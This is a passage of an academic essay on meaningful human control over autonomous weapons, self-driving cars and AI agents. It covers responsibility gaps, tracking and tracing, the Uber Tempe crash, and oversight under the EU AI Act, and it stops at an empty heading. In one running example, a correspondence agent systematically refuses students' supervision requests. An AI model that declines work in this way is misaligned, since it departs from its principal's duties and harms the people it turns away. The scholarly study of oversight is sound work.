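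Others deny the gap more broadly. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that no such gap exists, against both pessimists who want to halt the technology and optimists who want to bridge the gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the two sides talk past each other because much of their dispute stems from an older one about the significance of reactive attitudes, the feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to one another's conduct. It may be that nobody is responsible for the children's deaths in the sense of deserving the parents' resentment, but somebody nearly always is in the sense of owing them an answer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a strict form of answerability that does not depend on fault.

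In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the difficulty of blaming someone is only one of several problems that make up the responsibility gap. This seems right. Finding a guilty commander would not give the parents an explanation of why the drone dived, or make the next engineer see schools as part of the job. A sceptic who shows that someone is always to blame has therefore addressed only part of the worry.

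One can also accept the responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are desirable. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. If a machine makes the choice by a rule that everyone considers fair, no doctor has to live with having made it.

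That is attractive in a hospital, and Cummings gives some support for extending it to war, since she wrote that no combatant who kills someone accidentally ever truly recovers. But she also worried that autonomous weapons might make governments less inclined towards diplomacy. The burden of responsibility is one reason people hesitate before they kill, and a commander's hesitation over a launch might save lives in a way that a doctor's hesitation over a ventilator does not.

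Crootof raised the more practical objection that human control would not close the gap in criminal law. Suppose a well-trained operator makes an informed decision to launch a well-tested weapon, and the weapon unexpectedly does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately. It is clear who was in control, but international criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody acted wilfully, so no court can convict anyone. She proposed a system of "war torts" instead, under which states would be liable for serious violations and victims would receive compensation.

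If everyone involved behaved well, it is not obvious that anyone should be punished. If no one should be, then by the definition of a responsibility gap there is no moral gap, only an accident. The victims still need compensation, which Crootof's proposal would provide and a demand for more control would not. Her argument counts against promising that meaningful human control will put someone in prison, but not against using control to make the accident less likely.

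### Control as a way to limit risk

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp make that the main reason for wanting control. They agree with the sceptics that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm that a machine causes is either nobody's fault or the indirect fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that we should worry instead about control gaps, which exist when there is less control over a machine than is needed to keep its risks acceptable. The drone over the district has a control gap from the moment it takes off, even if it hits nothing and there is nobody to blame.

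*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly divides the old idea of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The division helps because the two need different remedies. Better records may be enough if somebody is responsible for a strike but investigators can't tell who. They won't prevent deaths from a weapon that is too dangerous to fly over a town.

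*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) takes a similar sceptical position. It defends the use of some autonomous weapons and denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question. If acceptable risk is what matters, a weapon that is safe enough without an operator does not need one, and a better sensor could close a control gap as well as a better-informed commander could. Human control is then one of several safety measures, and engineers may one day be able to replace it with a cheaper one.

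But "safe enough" has to mean more than better than people on average. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target in 2 strikes out of 100, each by a separate mistake. A fleet of 100 identical drones makes no mistakes, except for a 1% chance that a software fault sends them all to the wrong target. On average the drones make one mistake per 100 strikes, half as many as the crews, but when the fault occurs there are 100 wrong strikes instead of two or three. The numbers are invented, but Horowitz and Scharre were concerned about this problem. The obvious protection is a person who can ground the fleet after the first few strikes, even if that person doesn't approve each attack.

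Governments could act on much of this without settling what "meaningful" means. States that have joined the 1977 protocol must already examine whether a new weapon would break the law, and Crootof thought that adding the control principle to these reviews would help define it through practice. A review could require the makers to show how the weapon behaves when its surroundings change, list what it confuses with its targets, and set the area and flight time within which commanders may use it. It could also require a means of stopping the weapon, except where the weapon, like a ten-second shell, is gone before anyone could react. A review might approve the radar drone for use over open sea but not over any inhabited district. Ending the manufacturers' indemnity would give them a reason to report the weaknesses they find.

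Someone can doubt the responsibility gap and still support rules at least as strict as these. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that the idea of collective responsibility can help with the gap, but still concludes that states should prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop. Asaro would support that prohibition even for a drone that had passed every test. Cummings's case for certification gives him no reason to change his mind, because it assumes that fewer wrongful deaths would justify leaving the decision to a machine.

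## Whose reasons should a system follow, and which ones?

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a drone or a car must follow, so a state that wrote it into law would still have to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left this question open, and the verdict on the unlawful commander depends on the answer.

In 2020, the philosopher Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a partial answer for cars that can switch between human and automated driving.

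### From braking to getting home

They started from traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 model of driving. A driver plans the trip at the strategic level, chooses manoeuvres at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. Engineers can treat this as a theory of control in which a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations.

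Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this demanded too little. A passenger who types in an address would count as in control because the car responds to their plan, even if they had no idea how the car drives. Software that steers and brakes would also count as in control, though nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio kept Michon's levels and extended them with ideas from the philosophy of action. Donald Davidson observed that several reasons, nested inside one another, can explain a single action. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home early to be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered such reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. A proximal reason is close in time to a single action and is usually too simple to break down further. A distal reason is broader and more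 remote, and people act on it through many proximal ones.

Whether a reason is proximal depends on its place in the order, not on the length of the delay. If someone on Earth steers a rover on Mars away from a crater, the rover responds about 14 minutes later, but the reason for steering is still proximal.

Different people typically have reasons at different distances from the action:

| Reason | Michon's level | Who typically has it |
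|---|---|---|
| Brake now | Operational | Driver |
| Overtake this lorry | Tactical | Driver |
| Get home safely | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Keep well clear of other vehicles on every trip | Outside the model | Designer |
| Stop and help after an accident | Outside the model | Legislator |

A car can follow the reasons of designers and legislators who aren't present. According to a white paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, these reasons reach the car through legislation and through limits on the conditions in which it may drive itself. Engineers can also make the car drive more cautiously by lowering its top speed and increasing its distance from other traffic. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that people can hand over proximal decisions without losing control, much as a train passenger gets to work on time without choosing the train's speed.

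### A car that obeys every command

In 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry, killing the driver. Autopilot required drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued that this driver had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio pointed out that the car would have followed any proximal reason the driver acted on. If he had braked in time, it would have stopped. But he also had a distal reason, to reach his destination safely, and the car failed to respond to that. It did not detect the lorry. Before that, it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it did not pull over when he ignored its warnings. Better monitoring of the driver might have saved him even if the car had still not detected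 the lorry.

They concluded that more automation can increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the car respond better to people's reasons. In Sharkey's ranking, by contrast, control declines as the software does more.

To show how a designer might use the ordering, they suggested two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

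In one of their stories, Lucy distrusts automation and drives herself home through fog. The car leaves her in control until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, then swerves because driving straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the other, John sees the same wreck and tries to drive past it. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

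Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered John's car as an illustration, not a recommendation, and noted that other rules could give drivers more freedom. Even so, the car's rules wrongly assume that the more distal reason deserves priority. A driver's plan to catch a flight is more distal than her reason to brake for a child, but the car should brake even if she is late. The rules avoid the wrong result here only because road safety law is more distal than the plan and overrides it. If the law were bad or didn't cover the case, they could give the wrong answer. The ordering is useful for finding the reasons that bear on a car's behaviour, but it can't show how much each should count.

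### Motivating or normative reasons

Lucy meant to drive straight, but her car swerved. Some drivers in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) felt control was being taken from them when the steering opposed their intention. Lucy might well have felt the same, but the wreck was a reason to swerve whether or not she knew about it.

Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous about which kind of reason a system should track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had written about intentions, plans, values and norms, which strictly speaking are not reasons, and other researchers had used "reason" for anything that motivates or explains behaviour. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People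 can make this kind of mistake anywhere on the proximity scale. A driver can be wrong about whether this is the exit for her office or whether the job is good for her.

He then argued that the tracking condition has to concern normative reasons. The condition gets much of its plausibility from theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which have to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control. The addict responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants a high, believes the drug will provide one, and takes it. But she can't act on her reasons to stop, such as her health or the job she might get. She therefore lacks responsiveness to normative reasons, and a condition based on the same theories should require that responsiveness of machines.

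This seems right, and it would reverse the verdict that the unlawful commander's weapon was under control, since the weapon did not respond to the normative reasons against her attack. In the case where a commander wrongly believes the truck is carrying rockets, a drone that tracks normative reasons would hold fire on detecting the refugees inside.

But engineers can only build into a drone what somebody believes the normative reasons to be, so in practice the drone will follow the opinions of its designers or the people who instructed them. Veluwenkamp's reading still affects how an examiner would judge the result. If the drone hits the refugees, it has failed to track the relevant reasons, even if it did exactly what its designers and its commander thought right.

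### Reasons that belong to everyone

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hoped that working out whose reasons a system follows would show who controls it. Veluwenkamp thought normative reasons might make this impossible, because some belong to nobody in particular.

Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. If a man should visit a woman in hospital because she is his mother, a stranger doesn't share that reason. If he should visit because it would make her happy, the reason is agent-neutral, since anyone who could make her equally happy has an equally strong reason to go. Classical utilitarians, who hold that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, think all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

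Suppose systems should track normative reasons, and a drone breaks off its dive because there are children beside the radar. The commander, the designer and the legislator all share that reason, so an investigator could establish that the drone tracked it perfectly without knowing which of them was in control. Motivating reasons don't raise this problem, because a belief or a desire always belongs to someone.

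Veluwenkamp saw three ways for defenders of the tracking condition to respond. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but that would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to decide who is responsible and use tracing instead, which he thought was the most plausible option.

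The last option gives up relatively little, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already required tracing as well as tracking. But it means a court could not work out whom to hold responsible just from a list of the reasons a car follows and the people who have them, even if the list were complete.

### The secretary and the students

Baum and colleagues accept that the reasons must be normative but try to keep them connected to a particular person. They write about AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own, and they call the person who delegates work to an agent its principal.

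In the running example, the leader of a research group has an agent that manages her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But over a week the agent disproportionately refuses students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice and compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators.

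This can happen without any rule against students. Suppose the leader has 24 slots and gets 40 requests, half of them from students. The agent gives each slot to whoever asks first. Journalists and collaborators ask weeks ahead and get 18 slots, which leaves six for the students. The agent refuses 16 requests, 14 of them from students. Anyone who checked those 14 refusals one at a time would find that the diary was full. The agent has followed every proximal reason but missed a distal one, the leader's commitment to teaching her students.

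Approving each message in advance would take away most of the benefit of having the agent, and might not reveal the pattern anyway. Baum and colleagues therefore want the principal to set out her distal reasons before the agent starts work, in what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which the group leader might fill in like this:

- **Purposes:** keep the correspondence moving and protect time for research.
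- **Authorisation boundaries:** never send an unpublished manuscript to anyone outside the project.
- **Considerations:** supervision usually takes priority over interviews, even if the journalist asked first.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask her before refusing the same student twice.

No list of this sort could be complete. For example, she may be entitled to decline interviews she didn't seek, but that default no longer applies if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues expect her to inspect what the agent has done, notice what she left out and revise the agenda. She might learn from the first week's refusals that she cares more about supervision than her instructions suggested.

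They reply to Veluwenkamp that the reasons in an agenda come from the principal's roles. She has a duty to teach these students because she supervises them, and a duty to keep certain work confidential because her institution requires it. Even if the ultimate case for confidentiality applies to everyone, it is part of this agenda because of her position. The agent therefore tracks her own reasons, and she can be responsible for what it does.

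It is less clear that tracking explains whose control an agent is under. If two group leaders had the same duties and identical agendas, their agents would treat identical requests identically, so nobody could tell from their responses which leader controlled which agent. An investigator could tell by asking which leader's revisions to her agenda would change each agent's behaviour. But that test shows whose written instructions an agent follows, and instructions express what a person believes her reasons are. If a leader forgets to mention her students, her agent can follow the agenda perfectly and still miss her normative reason to teach them.

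Baum and colleagues can explain that case as a failure by the principal to specify the agenda properly. The agenda identifies the person, and her role supplies the standard for criticising what she put in it. This is workable, but it is close to Veluwenkamp's last option, because her responsibility comes mostly from her position and what she could have done in it.

### When there is no single principal

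The reply also depends on having a single principal. Baum and colleagues say their analysis of responsibility would need further work to cover cases where several people share oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or the principal is an institution. Many of the systems in this debate fall into these categories. A driverless taxi has a passenger, an operating company, a manufacturer and a road authority, and the radar drone has a commander, its makers and a government.

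Roles still help in such cases. The manufacturer has a duty to build brakes that work and the operating company to maintain them, so a brake failure can lead investigators to one or the other. Roles help less when everyone has done their job and their reasons conflict. The group leader also faces conflicts, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, but both duties are hers and she can decide between them. A passenger has no comparable authority over a cyclist. The cyclist isn't one of the taxi's principals and has written no agenda for it, though she may have more at stake than anyone inside.

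A fuller role theory could deal with part of this by assigning someone to decide. A transport ministry could set the order of priority, and manufacturers could be responsible for following it. But the ministry would still need a reason for choosing that order, which its role does not provide.

### A cyclist and a line on the road

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a conflict. A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. It would have to enter the oncoming lane to overtake, which the traffic rules forbid.

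They gave each of three people a score between 0 and 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side and falls as it moves further across the centre line. The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The cyclist's score depends on how close the car comes, with a limit of 8 metres, and on whether it stays that close for more than 5 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the car has to plan again, and the planner can then reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

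Without this check, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the driver's fell to zero, and the cyclist's also fell, because people dislike having a car close behind them. With the check, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line to overtake and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and the cyclist's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

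A designer could cite the tracking condition in favour of either car. The traffic law is more distal than the driver's hurry under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's illustrative rules, so the car should stay where it is. But Suryana and colleagues score staying there as neglecting both the driver and the cyclist. They acknowledge that their trigger "does not resolve value conflicts" and only signals that the current plan may no longer fit somebody's reasons. The planner's weights then determine what the car does. In this simulation, a few seconds of impatience outweighed a traffic rule. In a real car, an engineer would probably have chosen the weights that allowed this.

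The scoring also shows why Veluwenkamp's distinction matters in practice. The policymaker's score depends only on the car's position relative to the line. But the reason for the rule is presumably the danger of a head-on collision, which is slight on an empty road and great when a lorry is coming. The score would be the same in both cases, although a separate part of the system is supposed to prevent collisions.

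Experts don't simply apply the rule either. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert thought overtaking acceptable if the opposite lane was empty, and several expected the driver to take the wheel and overtake. Relying on the driver would settle the conflict in favour of whoever can reach the wheel, and it wouldn't work in a driverless taxi. *CARE-Drive* (2026) uses a similar case, with double solid lines, to test whether AI models that interpret images and text change their decisions when the reasons change.

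### What is left to politics

Mecacci and other researchers later studied a different conflict, at a zebra crossing. They arranged those involved in four levels, from lowest to highest: pedestrians, drivers, vehicle designers and the road authority. The crossing responds to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above. Normally, this means cars stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up automated cars, priority passes to the drivers, who may honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian but still may not hurt anyone.

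The researchers acknowledged that this scheme involves a moral choice. Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to what happens at the crossing, and the researchers put pedestrians first because they are more vulnerable. Someone who cared more about traffic flow could reverse the two levels and leave everything else unchanged.

The tracking condition excludes some designs, such as a car that responds only to its pedals, or an agent that handles every message sensibly but neglects its owner's students. It also gives a reason to object to a manufacturer that trains cars to copy human drivers, since those cars may learn to speed wherever people speed. The manufacturer would then be making exceptions, without authority, to laws that an elected legislature had passed. If a society wants cars to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, its legislature can specify when this is allowed.

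But the condition does not determine what the legislature should say. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which reasons a particular system should follow. Baum and colleagues expect careful principals with similar jobs to write different agendas, and conclude that the people an agent affects must be able to challenge what it does. They add that these people need recognised standing and resources to do so, and that software cannot supply either.

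Political procedures are a reasonable way to set priorities on the road, because drivers and cyclists can usually both vote for the people who make the rules. They work much less well for the drone over the district, because the government that decides how much risk to accept near a school does not answer to the families who live there. The families' reasons affect its decision only as far as humanitarian law or its officials' consciences require.

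## Must one person understand the system?

Veluwenkamp preferred to let the tracing condition settle who is responsible. That is a lot to expect from a condition that already requires one person to have both technical understanding and awareness of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted one person to have both in order to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame.

### What a general would have to know

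Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous drone shows how demanding this is for one person. The right-hand column applies the list to the drone that searches a district for a radar.

| What the general must assess | What the answer depends on in the radar case |
|---|---|
| Its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be present | The maker's test results and recent intelligence about the district |
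| Whether it can comply with the law of war in this battlespace | How its software behaves near schools, and legal advice |
| Whether the mission calls for closer human supervision | A forecast of how the district will change over six hours |
| Whether staff could deactivate it immediately | The radio link and the enemy's ability to jam it |
| Whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over | A security engineer's view of code that the general has never seen |
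| How well its operators have trained, technically and in the law | Training records and some knowledge of the people |

No general could work all this out alone, and some of the answers go out of date within hours. Saxon expected these weapons to increase the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Armies want such weapons partly for their speed, which leaves the general less time to go through the list. The general's awareness of responsibility may also weaken. Several researchers have argued that people who rely on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the consequences.

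### Understanding and being able to understand

The condition is easier to meet if the general only has to be in a position to understand the drone. But access to the information shouldn't be enough to put the general in that position, because someone with two hours to read a 600-page manual before the launch has no real chance of absorbing it.

A sensible test would be whether the general could have found out by doing what the role requires in the time available. The general could have checked training records and the state of the radio link, but could have learned about the risk of tampering only if somebody had already examined the software and written a summary that a non-specialist could use. Whether a general is in a position to understand therefore depends heavily on other people's work.

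### One person or a team

One response is to drop the requirement that a single person understand the system. Nobody understands every part of an airliner, yet few people would say that airliners are out of control. A defender of collective understanding could argue that the drone is also under control if the general's staff can answer all six questions between them.

An organisation can have knowledge of a system without anyone using it, as when programmers know a weapon's limits but the commanders who launch it don't. A pilot, by contrast, can rely on mechanics because the airline has procedures for telling the pilot about a faulty part and grounding the aircraft.

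The most plausible version of the condition therefore requires one person to know the limits that affect their own decision and to have good grounds for trusting others about the rest. The general can leave reading the code to others, but must know that a competent person has examined it and would have reported a serious weakness. Much of what the general must understand is therefore the organisation, which the general can also misunderstand.

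### Systems that nobody can fully explain

A team can't pool knowledge that none of its members has. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting many numerical settings until its outputs fit the training examples. What it learns about schools may be spread across many units, each of which also helps recognise other things. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about how it works. He worried that such processes could make humans less central to science.

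In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to scientific tools and argues that Humphreys overstated the problem. Some cancer researchers want to know the mechanism that produces a tumour, and an opaque model is little use to them because they can't match its parts to biological entities and processes. Others want to sort tumours into molecular types. They can check the model's classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the model produced them.

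Ratti also points out that people make many of the choices that shape an opaque model, such as what data to train it on and which errors matter most. Suppose designers test two versions of the drone's software on scenes containing 100 radars. The first finds 95 of them but also marks 40 lorries as radars. The second finds 70 and marks 2 lorries. A designer who picks the first accepts many more wrong targets in return for fewer missed radars. The designer can understand that choice and answer for it even if nobody can explain why the network misidentified a particular lorry.

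This fits the wording of the tracing condition, which refers to a system's capabilities and possible effects but not its inner workings. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

But knowing how a system behaved in tests is not always enough. A cancer model can take the same kind of shortcut as the classifier that detected snow, and Ratti accepts that scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate. A hospital can catch many of the resulting errors with a laboratory test before treating the patient, but a commander may discover the drone's shortcut only when the drone hits something. Opacity therefore matters most when people can't check an output before acting on it and the conditions differ from those of the tests.

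### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

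The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before briefly classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigators' report quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

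The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, the braking that the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

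Opacity explains little of this. Even if nobody could say why the classification kept changing, the engineers could explain the rule that discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement and the rule that delayed the brakes.

The people involved each knew something important:

- The operator had instructions to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
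- The designers had made the operator the main protection in an emergency. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving tests, without fully replacing them.
- Managers had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months earlier, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). They had recordings of the operators but rarely reviewed them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the company's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

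The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, Smart Cities Dive reported. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, but nobody who had designed the car or decided how to staff it was criminally punished.

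Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends on how we read it. The operator was in a position to understand that the car could fail and that people would blame her if she wasn't watching. The managers were arguably in a position to understand the danger too, since they could have watched the recordings. If being in a position to understand is enough, Uber's test programme met the tracing condition, but this did not prevent Herzberg's death.

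If someone must actually understand the risk, accept responsibility for it and be motivated to prevent harm, it is hard to name anyone who qualified. The operator didn't act on her instructions. The designers relied on her attention, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised how easily people become complacent when they supervise automation.

The car failed the tracking condition, so a defender of the weaker reading can correctly reply that it was not under meaningful human control anyway. But if people can meet the tracing condition without doing anything to make a harm less likely, the condition is useful only for finding someone to blame, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted it to do more.

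### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four problems, which have different causes and can arise even with machines that don't learn. Only some of these problems arose in the Tempe case.

| Gap | What is missing | At Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for the harm | Hard to find, since the operator was watching television |
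| Moral accountability | People who can explain to those affected why they and the system acted as they did | Mostly closed afterwards, because the car's logs recorded the last seconds |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and defend their decisions to citizens | Serious, because Arizona's agencies had collected no safety information from the companies testing there |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | Serious, because managers rarely checked whether operators were watching the road |

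The operator's conviction may have addressed culpability, though she arguably bore more than her share of the blame. It did nothing about the lack of public accountability or active responsibility. Fixing the lack of active responsibility requires the more demanding version of tracing.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Herzberg's family would have wanted an explanation even if everyone had behaved perfectly, and Baum and colleagues argue that somebody would still have owed them one. Their account builds on earlier work by one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. They hold a principal who delegates work to an AI agent strictly answerable for any harm of a kind that her role requires her to guard against. As with strict liability, she is answerable even if she was not at fault.

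A person who is answerable owes an account of what happened, but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. The principal might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse herself by admitting that something went wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, others may blame her.

The philosopher David Shoemaker's view of answerability rules this out. He thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement and they had an opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. Suppose the research-group leader gives her correspondence agent a careful normative agenda and inspects its work, but the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. She had no opportunity to prevent that leak.

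Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against a leak, so she had the kind of opportunity that answerability requires, whether or not her precautions worked.

The reply depends on describing the harm broadly. Anyone who puts a self-driving car on the road can take precautions against hitting pedestrians, but far fewer people could have guarded against a fault that appears only when the software reclassifies a pedestrian several times. The broad description seems right here because the family's complaint is that the car killed Herzberg, whichever rule in the software caused it.

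Baum and colleagues add that the people affected still have the right to demand an answer even if the principal can't reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. Several people can also each owe a full answer for the same harm, and none of them can reduce what they owe by blaming another. The group leader may have to answer for the leak because of her role, and the provider because its software failed to follow her agenda.

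They present this account of responsibility as their version of tracing for AI agents. It covers one part of the condition, since a principal who accepts the arrangement knows that others may call her to account. But it doesn't guarantee technical understanding. A general could go through Saxon's list as carefully as possible and still not know how the drone would behave beside a school. He would be strictly answerable for the strike because he had a chance to take precautions, even though nobody had the understanding that tracing requires.

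Baum and colleagues restore some of that understanding through duties that apply before any harm occurs. The principal must be able to inspect what the agent does and revise its agenda. If she can't oversee the system properly, she has a duty not to deploy it yet. These duties achieve much of what the tracing condition is meant to achieve. Without them, strict answerability would make someone face the family, but that person might be able to offer only an apology.

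### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues quote it, the design must enable overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, those who use a system, to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

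The Act's oversight requirement resembles the weaker reading of tracing, because the overseer has to be able to understand what the system can and can't do, but not its inner workings. How much oversight the Act requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Unlike the tracing condition, Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to recognise that others may hold them responsible. If a company trained an employee thoroughly in the limits of its recruitment software, but the employee assumed that any unfair rejection was the vendor's fault, the company might well comply with the article without anyone meeting the tracing condition.

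According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Article 14 won't cover the radar drone, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. It wouldn't apply directly to a car like Uber's either, because cars have their own approval rules.

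## Can the two conditions be met by degrees?

The AI Act lets the amount of oversight vary with a system's risks but gives no scale for it, and the tracking and tracing conditions lack one too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required "sufficient" responsiveness to the relevant reasons, and thought engineers might need a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds to the facts. They didn't specify the sufficient level or the threshold because they expected both to change with the system's job. They allowed that probabilistic machine-learning systems could meet the tracking condition, which rules out requiring that a system never fail. A drone that recognises 99 schools out of 100 might therefore pass, and so might one that recognises 90.

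A necessary condition can set a threshold on something that varies by degrees. For example, a licensing office can refuse anyone who can't read a number plate at 20 metres, but someone who can read it at 40 metres gets the same licence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven often wrote as if a system either is or isn't under meaningful human control, but they also wrote that designers can enhance this control, which suggests that one system above the threshold can be under more control than another. The threshold is enough for an inspector deciding whether to approve a drone, but an engineer needs a scale to choose between two designs.

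### What could vary

A system can follow more or fewer of the relevant reasons, and follow each more or less reliably. Suppose one drone recognises schools, hospitals and homes 90% of the time, while another recognises schools 99.9% of the time but never recognises hospitals or homes. The first is safer near a hospital and the second near a school. To say which tracks the relevant reasons better overall, we have to decide how much each reason matters and how often it will arise.

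A drone with the same reliability can also be much more dangerous in one place than in another. If a drone fails to recognize one school in 100, and 50 of every 1,000 targets are near schools, an air force should expect about one strike beside a school in every 2,000 launches. If 500 of every 1,000 targets are near schools, it should expect about ten. A reliability threshold for the drone's software alone would not account for this difference.

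The tracing condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how deeply people understand the system and how many of them do. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, hold that people control a system more meaningfully the more practical skill and theoretical knowledge they have, and that ideally more than one person would meet the condition. Extra people help if one can step in when another is absent, but ten officers who have all read the same one-page summary help much less, since together they know no more than any one of them does.

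The degree of control can also change after a system goes into use. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes how users learn from experience or further training and how manufacturers update the software. He presents these changes as improvements, but an update could reduce control if it made a car behave in ways its driver didn't expect. Any score would therefore apply only to one version of a system and its users at the time. Calvert also argues that backup systems can increase control, though the theory has not so far included them.

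### Four properties for designers

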